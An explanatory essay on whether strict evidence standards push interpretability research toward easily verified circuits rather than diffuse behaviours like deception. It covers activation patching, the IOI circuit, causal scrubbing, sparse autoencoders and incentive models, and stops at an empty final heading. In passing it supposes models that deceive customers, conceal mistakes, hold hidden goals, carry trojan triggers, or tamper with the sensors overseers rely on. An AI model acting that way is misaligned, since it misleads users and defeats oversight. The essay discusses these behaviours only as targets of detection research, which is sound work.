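# Do strict verification standards steer interpretability research toward easily checkable mechanisms?

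## What interpretability researchers check, and how strictly

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computations a model performs, roughly as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. This is needed because engineers write the training process for a modern model but not the resulting procedure, which exists only as millions, billions or trillions of numbers. Many researchers hope that they will one day be able to tell from those numbers whether a model is deceiving its users, which may not be clear from its output alone.

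Much of the field's best-verified work is far from that goal. It concerns small models, artificial tasks and compact mechanisms, while deception and similar behaviours are spread out and hard to define. One possible cause is the field's verification standard, meaning the evidence researchers or reviewers require before they accept a claim about how a model works. If only clearly defined claims can meet the standard, researchers may end up studying clearly defined mechanisms. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what they check. The field has no single set of rules, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes its standards as still evolving.

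### Components, circuits and two kinds of experiment

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score called a logit for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. The additions come from two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the numbers at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input.

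A circuit is a small set of these components that researchers believe carries out one particular behaviour. The basic test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing how the behaviour changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may depend on the output's usual level, so the model can break for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes what varies between texts but keeps the usual level.

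Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre run, then overwrites one component's activation in the Colosseum run with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap for each component shows where the model holds that information. Ablation would also pick out components that handle English or locations in general, but patching leaves them out because both prompts are English sentences about a building's location.

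The direction of the swap affects which components a test can detect. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour, and the "corrupted" prompt is an altered version of it. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the output depends on components A and B together, restoring only one does nothing because the other is still wrong, so a researcher who runs only the sufficiency test will overlook both. If either A or B is enough by itself, the necessity test fails to detect them, because corrupting one leaves the other working.

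Researchers usually put a number on the effect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, uses the share of the behaviour that a patch restores:

share restored = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A score of zero means the patch did nothing, and a score of one means it fully restored the clean behaviour. This score is less objective than it looks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several metrics and several ways of corrupting prompts, and found that the choice could change the interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result holds for the kind of prompt tested and may not hold for others.

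### A worked example from 2022

The best-known attempt to find a circuit and then check it thoroughly is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model was far from the state of the art even then and is tiny compared with the models of 2026, but the study is still useful because the team specified precisely what a correct circuit would have to do.

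In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

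A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the model's computation backwards from the output, using a form of patching that changes only the signal that one component sends directly to another. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, that together approximate this procedure.

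| Class of attention head | What it does in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | Detect that a name has occurred before and pass on its earlier position |
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the repeated name to the token after it |
| Induction Heads | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name |
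| Name Mover Heads | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Push against the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over the copying if the Name Mover Heads stop working |

When the team disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly compensated for the loss. A researcher who relied on that one ablation would have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter.

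So the team needed tests for the circuit as a whole. They kept the circuit running normally and mean-ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but erased the information about which name was repeated. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C works normally, and F(M) is the same average for the full model M. The team defined three criteria.

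**Faithfulness** means that the circuit performs about as well as the model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The team measured a gap of 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. But a naive circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so a cruder account of the model did at least as well on this criterion.

**Completeness** guards against missing parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Put plainly, if a researcher damages the circuit and the full model in the same way, both should get worse by the same amount. If the model has a spare part that the circuit leaves out, the model will carry on where the circuit fails. Nobody can run this test in full, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. The team tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found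 only small gaps. Then they searched step by step for the most damaging subsets and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. (It is a coincidence that faithfulness gave the same percentage. There it was good news.)

**Minimality** tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit C, there should be some set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large, meaning that removing v clearly changes the score F once K is gone. K is removed first because removing one of several interchangeable heads has no visible effect until the others are gone too. Every component passed, though some changed the score by little more than 1% of the original logit difference.

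Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John, the wrong name, had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

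The team also acknowledges that the circuit covers only attention heads. In early trials, the model still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP after the first layer, but it could not do the task at all when they disabled all of those MLPs together. They left a closer study of the MLPs' role to future work. The circuit also failed the hardest completeness test, so even this detailed, carefully checked explanation of how a small model picks one word was known to be incomplete. The team reported this, and later researchers still adopted the circuit as a textbook case, which suggests that strict completeness was a goal rather than a requirement for acceptance.

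### The standards, from loosest to strictest

The evidence in the IOI work falls somewhere in the middle of the range that researchers offer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) orders that range using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks association lowest, then intervention, then reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Its pilot study coded 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing how strongly each claim was worded with how strong the method behind it was. A finer scale is more useful here because much of the argument about strictness concerns differences among methods that all intervene on the model.

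**Suggestive examples** are the loosest standard of evidence. A researcher finds the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, notices what they have in common and proposes a label. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. The method takes a few hours, but researchers can easily miss evidence against a label because they are looking at the same inputs that suggested it.

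**Correlation** takes more work to check. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. They need a labelled dataset and held-out examples to score the probe on. A good score establishes that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that probing and several other techniques can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights, so a plausible result may be an artefact.

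Causal intervention includes ablation and activation patching. It requires prompts that differ only in the relevant detail, a measure of the behaviour, and at least one extra run of the model for each component tested. The results can refute the claim that a component matters. A weak version of this standard requires only a single ablation. By 2022, about the strictest version was the one applied to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which was tested for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

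**Causal scrubbing** tests an explanation's claims about what each component computes, as well as its list of components. Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory where the IOI team worked, developed it because researchers were mostly checking their interpretations by ad hoc methods that relied on judgement. A researcher must first write the explanation as a diagram of which component computes which quantity. An algorithm then swaps the activations that should be interchangeable according to the diagram. If the explanation is right, the swaps should preserve the model's behaviour.

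Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which a model receives three numbers and must report whether either of the first two exceeds 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation from one input should work equally well in the other. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making every replacement the explanation permits, and does this repeatedly with randomly chosen inputs. If A tracks the exact size of the first number, and the model's answer depends on that size, the replacements will worsen the model's performance and the explanation will fail.

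Mean ablation of everything outside a circuit cannot catch that mistake, because the components inside the circuit keep their true activations however the researcher describes them. The algorithm also requires an exact explanation, and a phrase like "these heads handle names" is too vague for it to test. Redwood Research demonstrated the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance and on a two-layer language model, and acknowledged that some incorrect explanations would still pass.

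**Ground-truth recovery** scores an explanation against independent knowledge of the right answer. Someone builds a model with a known mechanism, or trains a known trait into it, and researchers see whether their method finds it. This check is a little hard to place on the scale because success is evidence for the method, and researchers must still assume that the method also works on ordinary models. Such models are still useful for calibration. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied a set of statistical tests to six published circuits, including both synthetic circuits, which people had written into the model, and circuits that researchers had discovered. Among the discovered ones, a circuit for completing the documentation of computer code passed the test for minimality. But in the same study, removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect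 on how well they approximated the model, so those two had included many unnecessary connections.

**Formal proof** is the strictest check. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick out the largest of a few numbers, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. More recently, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied formal verification to real language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, but with a narrower target. Many interpretations rest on a stand-in network that imitates part of the model in a more readable form. Ladner and Althoff proved upper limits on how much the stand-in's output can differ from the original's when words are replaced by synonyms. Their verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model, so they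 treated each layer separately. In GPT-2, the gap grew so large in the later layers that, in their view, it arguably rules out meaningful interpretation.

Most published work has stayed well below the top of this scale. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, found that most studies used ad hoc evaluations and shared no theoretical foundation. Because few researchers applied strict standards, those standards could have steered the field only through what people expected or admired.

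### Why the price rises with size and vagueness

Larger models have more components to test, and the number of combinations grows even faster. It doubles with every component added to a circuit, so ten more heads would multiply the subsets in a full completeness test by 1,024. Because components can be redundant, researchers can't easily skip testing these combinations. Findings from a smaller model also may not hold in a larger one. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that most affected the output did not attend to the two names.

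People who want results on the largest models therefore tend to give up some rigour. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, as making this trade-off. The method replaces parts of the model with readable stand-ins and traces the computation through them, so the researcher also has to ask whether the stand-ins are accurate.

Verifying mechanisms in large models may be getting easier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons in bulk. If Cammarata is right, a model's size will be less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. But researchers who understand most neurons individually would still have to verify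 how thousands of them produce a behaviour together.

Vagueness in the behaviour being studied is a different obstacle, and faster computers help less with it. The IOI task is easier to study because its behaviour is precisely defined. It has one right answer, a single word long, so the logit difference measures success. Changing a name changes the answer, so clean and corrupted prompts are easy to write. Sentences with three unrelated names provide a neutral background for ablation, and researchers can compare the model's computation with a short rule.

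Deception is diffuse. It has no sharp definition, no single right answer and, as far as anyone knows, no compact location in the model. Suppose a model working as a shop assistant tells a customer that an item is in stock when its records show otherwise. It may have deceived the customer, misread the records, or produced the sentence that usually follows such a question. To use activation patching, a researcher would want a second prompt that is identical except that the model has no intention to deceive, and it is unclear which words to change. The output could take many forms, so scoring it requires a human or AI judge, and judges disagree. We also can't infer much from a result in the shop about a model that conceals a mistake in a software project.

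Verification is still possible, but the researcher must defend a definition, a set of prompts and a scoring method before any experiment can count as evidence. A sceptical reviewer can reject any of these, whereas on the IOI task there was little about them to dispute.

Companies now mostly want answers to diffuse questions. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-standing focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms to safety work that would be useful sooner. That work includes investigating real misbehaviour, which often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which features of the situation drove its decision. Researchers can't generate 100,000 clean examples of such cases from a template.

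### Three ways a standard could steer research

"Strict standards steer research" could mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may say nothing about the others.

Standards could affect which projects people choose. A doctoral student who expects to need faithfulness scores and causal tests may drop deception as a topic and choose a task with a clear metric, before any reviewer is involved. This would be an example of the streetlight effect, searching where it is easy to look. Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI partly because it admits an interpretable algorithm. But that choice can't safely be attributed to a strict standard, since they formulated their three criteria in the same paper. Someone with no reviewers to satisfy, who wanted to understand a model for the first time, might well have picked the same task. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which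 projects researchers considered and abandoned, or whether their topics changed after expectations rose.

Standards could also affect which finished work gets published. Researchers might study diffuse behaviours but have their papers rejected, or never submit them. The evidence would be rejected manuscripts and a difference between what appears at conferences and what appears elsewhere. Interpretability has an unusually large body of work outside conferences. Causal scrubbing came out as a series of forum posts, and Barez and colleagues cite enough unreviewed work to give it its own colour in their chart of the field. Strict reviewers would therefore struggle to keep a result out of sight, though they could still make it less valuable to a researcher's career.

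The remaining possibility is that standards change how researchers narrow a broad question to make it testable. A team might set out to learn whether models have hidden goals and end up measuring something it can score. A count of research topics would miss this change, because the paper would still have "hidden goals" in its title. Some narrowing is deliberate and sensible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, urge researchers to pick a proxy task, which is an objective, scorable task that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can measure directly. One of their examples is working out the hidden goal of a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known trait. Another is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

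Tasks like these let researchers find out that they are wrong, which a loose discussion of hidden goals does not. But planted goals are only a proxy for goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, which may look different inside the model. Even a strict test on planted goals therefore can't show whether a method would find accidental ones.

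## The view that strict standards narrow what gets studied

Some interpretability researchers think people in their field too often study questions they can settle instead of the ones they care about, partly because of what the field accepts as proof. They argue mainly that strict standards can come too early. Scientists in a mature field can insist on precise measurement because they know what is worth measuring, but those in a young field who copy that standard may end up measuring whatever they can.

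*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 Anthropic essay by Olah and Jermyn, makes the fullest case for this view. They point out that new sciences are rare, so nearly all scientists train in established ones, where people already agree on methods and standard measurements. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement, and still argue over whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of "features". Olah and Jermyn want researchers to keep measuring, but also to treat a careful look at a model as a source of results in its own right.

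### Why a single number is easy to defend

A summary statistic reduces a large body of data to one number and can lose much of the information in it. Anscombe's quartet, a standard teaching example, consists of four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. On a graph, one is a loose cloud around a line and another is a smooth curve.

Olah and Jermyn suggest that such numbers are popular partly because they fit the usual formats. A line plot needs only one number per point, and scientists in almost any field can read it. Showing the inside of a model in more detail requires a custom display, often an interactive one.

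Numbers are also defensible. By the unspoken rule they describe, a researcher who presents data in a familiar format is "in the very worst case still doing science". That rule makes sense where people have learned which statistics to trust and how those statistics can fail. In interpretability, the same rule can make a weak result with error bars look safer than a good observation without them.

A young field also lacks a list of hypotheses to test. Physicists who study gravitational waves might test general relativity against one named rival, and a single measurement can decide between them. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and no experiment designed to choose among the listed sources would have revealed it. Something similar could happen with deception. A researcher who asks whether a model represents deception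 in its early or late layers will get a number even if nothing in the model corresponds to the word.

Olah and Jermyn are harshest on papers that define a metric, claim that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. They call this cargo-cult science, physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that copies the outward forms of science. Such papers put their care into the measurement rather than into the doubtful claim that the metric tracks the property.

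### A metric that improved while the features got worse

Their example comes from their own team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into many separate features, hoping that each will mean something to a person. Together, the features have to reproduce the original activations, but only a few should be active at once. Researchers usually encourage this sparsity with an L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to how strongly each feature is active. The penalty also causes shrinkage, where features are less active than they should be.

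Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this with a different penalty. For a feature with activation x, the charge was:

penalty = (A/B) × tanh(Bx)

A and B are constants that the researcher chooses, and tanh is a curve that rises and then flattens out. The penalty pushes a barely active feature towards zero, as L1 does. When a feature is strongly active, a little more activity barely increases the penalty, so the penalty does little to shrink it.

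The team measured how many features were active at once and how much of the original network's performance survived when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The new SAEs offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin, but the researchers found the features much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active very often, some more than 10% of the time, and a feature that responds to a tenth of all text is unlikely to have a narrow meaning. The team varied A and B over a wide range, tried small changes to the architecture, and eventually put the idea aside.

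So two respectable metrics misled a competent team. This is evidence of a poor choice of metric, but it is little evidence about strictness. The team was free to look beyond the scores, and the tanh penalty would have failed sooner under a stricter standard that also required interpretable features. The team later moved towards such a standard when the August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced evaluations of feature interpretability. This is the order Olah and Jermyn recommend, in which researchers look first, build metrics from what they see, and initially treat those metrics sceptically.

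### The signal of structure

If researchers can't rely on established statistics, they need some other way to tell a discovery from an illusion. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern in the observations that could not have come from the measuring process or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object itself. Researchers don't have to understand the pattern to use it as evidence.

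Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A lens can produce flares and distortions, but not rows of detailed little compartments. Selective reporting ruins most statistical evidence, but even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them, the cells would still be real. Researchers use a significance test to check whether the data fit a prediction better than chance would, while the signal of structure applies to a pattern that nobody predicted but that is far too intricate to be chance.

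They find the same signal inside neural networks. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, some neurons detect curves, and the connections between those neurons form a pattern too orderly to be noise, though people can argue over what it means.

The obvious objection is that people see patterns everywhere. Olah and Jermyn agree that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and give an example of how their own test can fail. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. Some methods produce strikingly detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the original image. Researchers therefore have to consider every possible source of the structure. If the image could explain it, they need another argument or experiment to show that the network is involved. Olah and Jermyn consider the signal of structure the easiest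 way to find real phenomena, and more convincing when combined with other evidence.

This reply works well for discoveries like Hooke's but less well for deception. Suppose a researcher finds an intricate pattern of activations that appears whenever a model lies about its sales figures. The pattern may well be real, but it could reflect the wording of the prompts, the topic of money, or the model's knowledge that the figures are wrong. The test can establish that there is something to explain, but a safety team needs to know what the pattern represents. Olah and Jermyn's alternative is therefore a strong reason to accept exploratory work on diffuse behaviours, but a much weaker reason to trust a deception detector that comes out of that work.

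### From methods to topics

Olah and Jermyn write about what should count as evidence, and don't claim that standards push researchers away from particular subjects. The closest argument for that claim is in John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which claims that most AI safety researchers are searching under the streetlight, where it is easiest to look.

Wentworth's explanation is mainly about selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when outside observations can't be trusted. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Neither has behaved badly, but because progress is easier to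 measure than its effect on humanity's survival, the field gradually fills with researchers who, like Bob, chose easier problems.

A third character, Carol, starts on Alice's problem and notices its central difficulty. If a model can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, some failures become undetectable, and there is no easy way to validate a solution. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without reliable feedback, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. In Wentworth's account, she flinches away from the problem first and justifies doing so afterwards.

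Carol's story fits interpretability well, because the part she avoids is the part she couldn't check. But Wentworth assumes that the field is streetlighting, and is discussing AI safety as a whole. One reviewer on the forum LessWrong replied that much of this supposed streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, who would see ways to make progress where others see none. This suggests that the obstacle is a shortage of skill, in which case looser standards won't remove it.

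Other writers object to the demand that research be useful. After Nanda, Engels and colleagues urged interpretability researchers to test their progress on proxy tasks, Bau (2025) responded in *In Defense of Curiosity* with the story of Galileo. The Venetian Senate doubled Galileo's salary after he showed that a telescope could reveal ships hours before the naked eye could see them. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, where he found the moons of Jupiter. Critics of the proxy-task approach have complained more broadly that legible goals draw people away from deep questions, since nobody can predict what a fundamental discovery will be good for.

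But Galileo's discovery was easy to check, at least for anyone with a good enough telescope. A reader of Bau's post made almost the opposite point to Bau's, arguing that Galileo was curious about Jupiter because he could now hope for a definite answer. On that reading, he was drawn to a deep question because he had a way to verify the answer.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to stating the thesis outright. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and then have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside. As a result, "the surviving research is whatever cleared that bar", whether or not it led to any understanding. This is a selection argument about interpretability itself, but the bar is performance on a safety metric rather than a standard of proof. The post leans towards strict standards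 of proof. It criticises a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

None of these writers makes the whole argument that strict standards of proof steer interpretability away from diffuse behaviours. Making it requires combining Olah and Jermyn's account of defensible evidence with Wentworth's account of selection, and adding a reason why stricter standards would change what a sensible person chooses to study.

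### A model of project choice

Suppose a researcher can take on one project and wants the best expected return:

expected value = chance of passing the bar × reward for passing

The crisp project is to find the circuit for a well-defined task. The diffuse project is to explain when a model deceives its users, which would bring more recognition but is harder to prove. The bar is the evidence the researcher expects reviewers to require. The numbers below are invented.

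| Project | Reward | Chance, lower bar | Value, lower bar | Chance, higher bar | Value, higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Diffuse | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The researcher would study deception under the lower standard but chooses the circuit under the higher one, even though deception is just as important and no reviewer has rejected anything.

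The choice depends on a comparison of two ratios. The researcher picks the diffuse project when:

diffuse reward / crisp reward > crisp chance / diffuse chance

The reward ratio is 1.8 under both bars, but the ratio of chances rises from 1.6 (0.8/0.5) under the lower bar to 6 (0.6/0.1) under the higher one. Raising the bar therefore changes the choices only of researchers whose reward ratio lies between 1.6 and 6. Someone who values the diffuse project only 1.5 times as much will work on circuits under either bar, and someone who values it seven times as much will study deception under either. If most researchers have reward ratios below 1.6, the field will look as narrow as the thesis says it is, but strict standards will not be the cause.

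The thesis also depends on the standard being much harder on diffuse work than on crisp work. The higher bar cut the crisp project's chance of passing by a quarter. If it had cut the diffuse project's chance by a quarter too, to 0.375, the diffuse project would be worth 0.675 and would still win. In this example, the diffuse project stays ahead as long as its chance of passing is above one in three. A requirement for clean prompt pairs and a single correct answer would probably be much harder on diffuse work, but a requirement to publish code or repeat the experiment on a second model might not be.

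The researcher may also be able to publish elsewhere. Suppose a diffuse result that fails the higher standard can still become a blog post worth 0.5, while a circuit result that fails is worth nothing. The diffuse project is then worth 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.63, slightly more than the crisp one.

The researcher could instead narrow the question. A study of one planted lie might have a reward of 1.3 and a 0.5 chance of passing the higher bar, so its expected reward is 0.65. That is more than the expected reward of either original project, so under the higher bar the researcher would still study deception, but a narrower version of it.

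The model doesn't show whether any of this is bad, because a result "passes" when reviewers accept it, whether or not it is true. If most of the diffuse results that passed under the looser standard were wrong, the stricter standard has steered the researcher away from producing errors.

### The general form: paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when only some can be measured. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

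Holmstrom and Milgrom's first formal result supports the opponents, under certain assumptions. They imagine a building contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, finds all tasks equally tiring per hour, and will divide the time however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality pays more than an hour spent on details, so the contractor spends all the hours on punctuality. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

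Usually the tasks compete less completely. For a measurable task 1 and an unmeasurable task 2, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of bonus, a:

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly each becomes more tiring as the worker does more of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

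If the worker doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the denominator is 1. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 1.8, the rewards from the project-choice example. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1. If they compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus drops to 0.1. With strong enough competition it becomes negative, and the employer would do better to discourage the measurable task.

In research, the measurable task is work on crisp mechanisms, and the bonus is recognition for passing a strict check. The formula adds two things to the simpler model. First, when r is above zero and the numerator is positive, less noise in the measurement raises the best bonus. Better tests for circuits would therefore justify rewarding circuit work more, which could draw still more attention away from other work. Second, C₁₂ can be negative, which means that effort on one task makes the other easier.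 If work on small circuits teaches researchers how to study deception, rewarding it helps both. Much of the disagreement about strict standards is about whether C₁₂ is positive or negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedying this by splitting the tasks between two people. One has strong incentives to do the measurable work, and the other does the rest for a flat wage. In interpretability, this might mean funding some groups to explore diffuse behaviours without requiring circuit-style proof, while holding others to strict tests.

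The analogy is loose in places. Reviewers and funders are not a single employer with an agreed goal, and a publication bar is a threshold, while the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model rises steadily with measured performance. Their model also explains why a field would over-reward whatever it can measure, however strict its standards are. A reviewer with low standards who counts papers would create the same incentive.

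### What the view predicts

If strict standards are responsible, research topics should shift towards crisp mechanisms after standards rise, once projects already under way have finished. An equally strong focus on small circuits beforehand would count against the thesis. The rise has to be dated from when researchers began to expect stricter checks, which may be well before or after reviewers began to apply them. A test would also have to rule out changes in the models themselves, since a new kind of model can redirect a field by itself.

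The shift toward easily checkable mechanisms should also be larger in stricter venues. This is a better test, because a new model or a change in funding would probably affect strict and lenient venues alike. But researchers choose where to submit, so a strict conference might fill up with circuit papers simply because people who study circuits prefer it. The strongest evidence would be that the same researchers changed subjects after their usual venue became stricter.

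Finally, researchers who don't depend on peer review should be less affected, because they have more to gain from a result that would fail it. Anthropic's informal notes are a small example. Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says that some cover points the team is unlikely ever to write a paper about. Without reviewers to satisfy, the team could publish its failed tanh experiment in the February 2024 edition. But the research notes in that edition are all about how to train sparse autoencoders, a technical subject with plenty of numbers to optimise, so in this case the lack of peer review did not lead the team to a subject that is harder to measure.

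## The view that the wrong tests are to blame, not strict ones

Other critics argue that work on small models and artificial tasks flourished because researchers could find a mechanism, verify it and publish it without showing that it helped anyone fix a problem in a model people use. They want the field's standards to stay as strict as they are, but to test whether an explanation lets someone do something they couldn't do as well without it.

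### Casper's case against toy work

In a series of forum posts in 2023, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that people should judge interpretability methods the way an engineer judges a tool. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a neuron in an image classifier is a "dog neuron." If photographs of dogs activate it, the hypothesis has passed a weak test, since the neuron could respond to dogs while doing something more complicated. Casper considers the label meaningful only once the researcher does something useful with it.

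By that measure, Casper found several faults in the best-known work on circuits. Many papers relied on hand-picked examples. One influential 2017 paper on feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, opened with images that almost anyone could describe. Typical images from the deep layers of such networks are much harder to describe. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will improve the best case, while safety depends on the average or the worst. A large network also contains so many possible subnetworks that someone who searches through enough of them will eventually find one that fits an appealing explanation.

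The papers also rarely explained their choice of task, so readers can't tell whether a team tried several and reported only the one that worked. Wang and colleagues did say why they chose indirect object identification, but part of their reason was that it has an interpretable solution, which Casper sees as a problem in itself. People use neural networks for problems they don't know how to solve with an ordinary program. If a person can write down the rule in advance, the researcher has skipped the hardest part, coming up with the right hypothesis. Human experts supplied the hypotheses for toy tasks, and Casper doubts that this could ever work for a large model doing something nobody understands.

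Finally, researchers should have compared interpretability methods with simpler tools, but they compared them with each other or with nothing. Casper cites a 2020 experiment in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary images that activate it than from feature visualisations. Circuits have a similar weakness, because other researchers had shown that they could "train" a network to do a task just by deleting the parameters that didn't help. A subnetwork that performs a task may therefore be a compressed model that explains little.

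Casper's evidence that the whole field had this problem is weaker, because it rests on one person's judgment of four papers. These were the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, with "interpretability" in the title. Casper thought none of them tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. Casper did praise some of the circuit papers for their thoroughness, including the ablation tests by Wang and colleagues, and wanted exploratory work to continue, though as a smaller share of the total. So a paper could meet Casper's standard for careful verification without meeting the standard for usefulness.

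The proposed remedy was a set of benchmarks based on engineering problems. A good method should help people predict how a model will handle new inputs, control what it does, or replace it with something simpler. Casper and colleagues built one such benchmark from trojans, which are hidden triggers trained into a network to make it misbehave. They gave people the output of nine methods and asked them to identify 12 triggers in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, people chose the right answer less than half the time on average, and three of the four feature-visualisation methods did poorly. Casper's team knew of no other methods that could be used for the task, since most tools only explain how a network handles data the researcher already has.

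### A harsher verdict

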